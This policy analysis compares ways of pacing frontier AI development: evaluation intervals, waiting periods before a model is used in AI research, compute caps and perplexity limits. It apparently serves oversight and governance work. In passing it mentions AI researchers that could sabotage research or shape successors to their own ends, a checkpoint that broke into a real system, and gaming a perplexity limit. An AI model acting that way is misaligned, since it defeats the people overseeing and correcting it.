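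If the buffer is a factor of B and the company tests at every g-fold increase in effective compute, the average number of tests inside the buffer is log B / log g. For a sixfold buffer, the average is 2.6 tests with a twofold rule and 1.3 with a fourfold rule. With a sixfold rule like Google DeepMind's, it is exactly one, which leaves no margin, so Google DeepMind needed a larger buffer than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind promised an adequate buffer in its framework but didn't give a size. A company that tested only finished models, each with 20 times the effective compute of the last, would have a 40% chance of passing through a sixfold buffer without running a test inside it.

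The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on an alarm that goes off at the right level. To design one, a developer has to know what a model can do when it has a sixth of the effective compute it would need to be dangerous. That is feasible for a skill that improves gradually, such as the number of steps a model completes in a simulated cyberattack. It may be impossible for an ability that appears over just 1% of a training run, as some abilities have in small models.

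### What replaced the fixed intervals

Developers have since moved away from these numbers. Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three months to six. In 2026 the company reorganised its policy around Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026) has separate rules for the reports' scope, timing and external review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties tests mainly to planned deployments, including internal use of agents that substantially advance the company's capabilities. In its 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promises to test its most powerful models regularly but does not specify a multiple of compute.

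The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also sets no fixed interval. Signatories assess a model fully before they put it on the market. During development they run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They must also allow a safety margin for gains in capability after the assessment, but the code doesn't set its size.

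Testing every new model can be stricter than a compute rule when releases are frequent. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a model of how AI might speed up its own development, projects that computing power will grow about 2.8-fold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year and quadruples about every eight months. Anthropic could produce three generations in that time at its recent pace of one every 77 days. Under the old compute rule, however, an auditor who knew the size of a training run could work out when a test was due. It is harder to show that a company has broken a rule to test "regularly".

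More frequent tests are also harder to do well. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that thorough evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive, while fast release cycles leave less time to run them. Some now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Testers who set a low fixed budget to save money can underestimate what a model can do, especially a new one. AISI's partial remedy is software that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and directs computing power to where uncertainty remains high.

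Tests within a step give people more chances to observe, but they add time only if someone stops training because of a bad result.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

A mandatory waiting period adds time between generations regardless of test results. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from immediately using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The law is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

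During the wait, the proposal would only stop the company from using the new model for research. The company could still sell the new model and use its older models for research. The rule therefore slows the next generation only to the extent that the new model is better at research than the older ones.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the recommended 60-to-90-day restriction. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) adds that safety and security teams can still use the model, and that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and the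 race with rivals.

Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A delay like this can reduce danger even if it barely slows AI progress, because people use the time for specific safety work.

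### Longer and stricter versions

Patel likes Amodei's proposal but wants the company to release the model during the wait. Under his amendment, a developer could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using it for at least 90 days. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals abroad could not use it for that during the wait. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the public version, had also been released.

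The amendment would change a company's incentives. Under Amodei's rule, a company can keep its best model private and start using it for research after 60 to 90 days. Under Patel's, each day the company delays release also delays research use by a day, and a model it never releases can never help build another. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If the amendment were law, that pause would also keep those models out of its capability research.

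*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) applies the wait to checkpoints. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version staff used. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait may need to grow because more capable models can have problems that short tests miss, such as those that arise over long tasks or among large groups of agents.

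Wang's rule covers a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Suppose "substantially" means three points on some scale and a company improves its model two points at a time. No version would ever have to wait if each were compared only with the one just before it. Under Wang's rule, the second version has to wait because it is four points better than the last model that completed its wait. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" would need a similar definition in law.

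*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, tentatively proposes a much longer wait, in which companies would use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research. This would slow progress and also delay the point at which the AI systems doing the research are capable enough to sabotage it or to shape the next model to their own ends. A related idea is a *freeze*, which bars models above a fixed capability level from AI research, whereas the level permitted under a nine-month wait keeps rising.

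The table shows how far behind the research model would be on average, given a new generation every 77 days and progress of 14 ECI points a year.

| Rule | Wait | Generations behind | ECI points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Wang's checkpoint rule | 10 to 90 days | 0.1 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.5 |
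| Patel's amendment, if release takes 60 days | 150 days | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| AI Futures Project's suggestion | 9 months | 3.6 | 10.5 |

A fixed wait becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If a company produced a new generation every 14 days, a 60-day wait would keep its research more than four generations behind.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the shorter waits may end before anyone finds a failure. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that a checkpoint had broken into a real system in January. A 90-day wait starting that month would have ended in April, while a nine-month wait would have lasted until October. These dates show that waiting is of little use if nobody reads the records. They don't show that every wait must last nine months, because Anthropic might have found the break-in sooner if a rule had required it to search.

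### Why the modelled delays are short

Researchers have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much these waits would delay advanced AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports median delays to two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the latest version of the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

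| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
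| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the old model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a wait lasts V days, and research proceeds at speed a with the old model and at the higher speed b with the new one. The wait then delays research by V × (1 − a/b) days. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait delays it by less than five days. The delay would be the full 14 days only if research stopped during the wait.

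In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If each generation brings a 14-day wait, people gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström chose assumptions that favour Anthropic. He assumes that nothing improves during the waits, and he warns that six generations may be a gross overestimate.

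Häggström's figure of 84 days shrinks considerably if research continues during the waits. If each of the six models makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the waits delay progress by 28 days, and if each doubles the speed, they delay it by 42. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is between the two, though the comparison is loose because their model continues until superintelligence and doesn't assume six generations. Even the full 84 days is only slightly longer than the recent interval between two Fable models.

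The six-week delay to pre-training gains even less time because it affects only one run, while the rest of the company's research continues. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever staff have learned since November. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of two or three days gained is slightly too low, but even several times that would be a short time.

These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, not just each major model. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In a variant of that model, ronbodkin found that changing one assumption, about how fast AI improves at judging whether research results have real value, moves the white-collar milestone from June 2027 to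 February 2029. That 20-month shift is far larger than the effect of any wait in the table.

Whether the extra time adds generations depends on how often the company releases models. If it kept releasing one every 77 days, a delay of 126 days would add 1.6 generations on the way to superintelligence, and the step between generations would be slightly smaller. If its releases slowed down in proportion, the delay would add none. Only part of the 126 days would fall inside the warning window, unless the window covered the whole period.

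Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra "year or two" that he has said could greatly reduce the risk. Limits on computing power might come closer to doing so. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping the share of computing power that companies devote to capability research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the most rapid phase of progress by a year. In their illustration, a company devotes 64% to this research before the cap. Such a cap slows research regardless of which model does the work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates the two measures as about equally good, perhaps with a slight advantage for caps, and favours using both. Caps would slow progress immediately, while lags would have longer-term benefits.

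### When a delay makes the next step larger

A common objection to delays is *overhang*, progress that accumulates unused and then arrives all at once. The effect depends on what a rule stops. If a company postpones a training run but keeps improving its methods, the next model includes the extra improvements. A six-week postponement could lengthen the interval between generations from 77 days to 119. At 14 ECI points a year, that would raise the expected step from 3 points to 4.6. If all steps were that size, the chance of skipping a 3-point window would rise from almost zero to about a third.

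This is one reason Wang's rule lets training continue and blocks only the use of the checkpoint. Her other reason is that developers would submit fewer checkpoints if they had to stop training each time. Under her rule, a company benefits from submitting more checkpoints. Suppose the last stage of training takes 60 days and the wait is 10 days. A company that submits only the finished model can use it on day 70. One that submits a checkpoint every 10 days can use the first on day 20, then a slightly better one every 10 days. Auditors get more checkpoints to examine, and the model that staff use improves in smaller steps. This incentive is weaker during pre-training, when an unfinished model may be less useful than the one the company already has.

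A wait before use creates an overhang too. If a company ended a nine-month wait, or broke the rule, the AI doing its research would improve by about 10 ECI points in a day, which is about as much as the largest single gain by any of the three leading developers since GPT-4. But people would have had up to nine months to examine the newer models, which they couldn't do if the company hadn't trained them yet.

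Ending the wait gradually would reduce the jump. If a government shortened it from nine months to three over a year, the research model would gain 18 months of progress in 12. That is faster than usual, but much less sudden than gaining nine months in a day.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting capability more directly, through *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below a shared limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. If they then lowered the limit gradually, the rule would also restrict the size of each advance in pre-training, which tests and waiting periods don't do.

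Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the proposal but point out several weaknesses. Companies would continue to discover better training methods, which someone could steal or use all at once when the limit ended. A company could also cheat, for example with a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. The limit would not cover post-training, which they think might be enough to turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. It could therefore still allow a large jump in capability after pre-training.

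Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They consider this a decisive objection only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. Some limits might also never end, or might end gradually. This argument is persuasive about time but less so about the number of generations, because a delay can add useful months and still end in one large jump in capability.

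### Competitors who do not wait

A company that waits alone may fall behind others that don't. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a rival reaches the danger level first, Anthropic's wait adds no time between the first visible failure and danger.

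The modelled delays weaken this objection. If a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by only 37 days, the company also loses roughly 37 days in the race, and the lead on Epoch AI's index has typically changed hands every 48 days anyway. The same delay can't be both ruinous for competition and worthless for safety, although a company in a very close race might still care about losing 37 days.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt it alone. Häggström rejects this position on moral grounds, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

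A US law would bind Anthropic's American rivals but not Chinese companies. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main US advantage is about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments, so the US could slow down and still speed up later if it had to. The argument weakens if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its computing power and US companies don't.

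Slower US progress might also slow China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the US has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

These replies make a good case for waits of weeks or a few months, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. He doubts that the US lead is anywhere near long enough for that, so he wants a pause followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

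### Frequent small releases

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* discusses a statement in which OpenAI argued that safety work can keep pace with innovation only if the company keeps learning through "iterative deployment". At a given rate of progress, more frequent releases mean smaller steps and more models to observe. They also reduce the overhang that builds up when a company holds back improvements for a long time.

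Evaluations don't add time between generations unless the next release has to wait for them. If a company releases a model every month and a thorough evaluation takes two months, two newer models are out by the time the results are ready. The evaluators may then report a failure in a model that most users have already stopped using.

A waiting period would make frequent releases more useful. The company could release a model every month, and a 60-day wait would keep each one out of capability research until evaluators had finished. Patel's amendment would go further by requiring that the public have at least 90 days to use a model before the company could use it in research to build the next one.

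*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* describes big advantages to iterative deployment, but warns that a developer may fail to anticipate what is coming when capability jumps, which is when the danger is greatest. It also warns that a company can treat safety requirements as boxes to tick. A long series of small, uneventful releases could make both problems worse, because staff would have little reason to expect the next release to be different.
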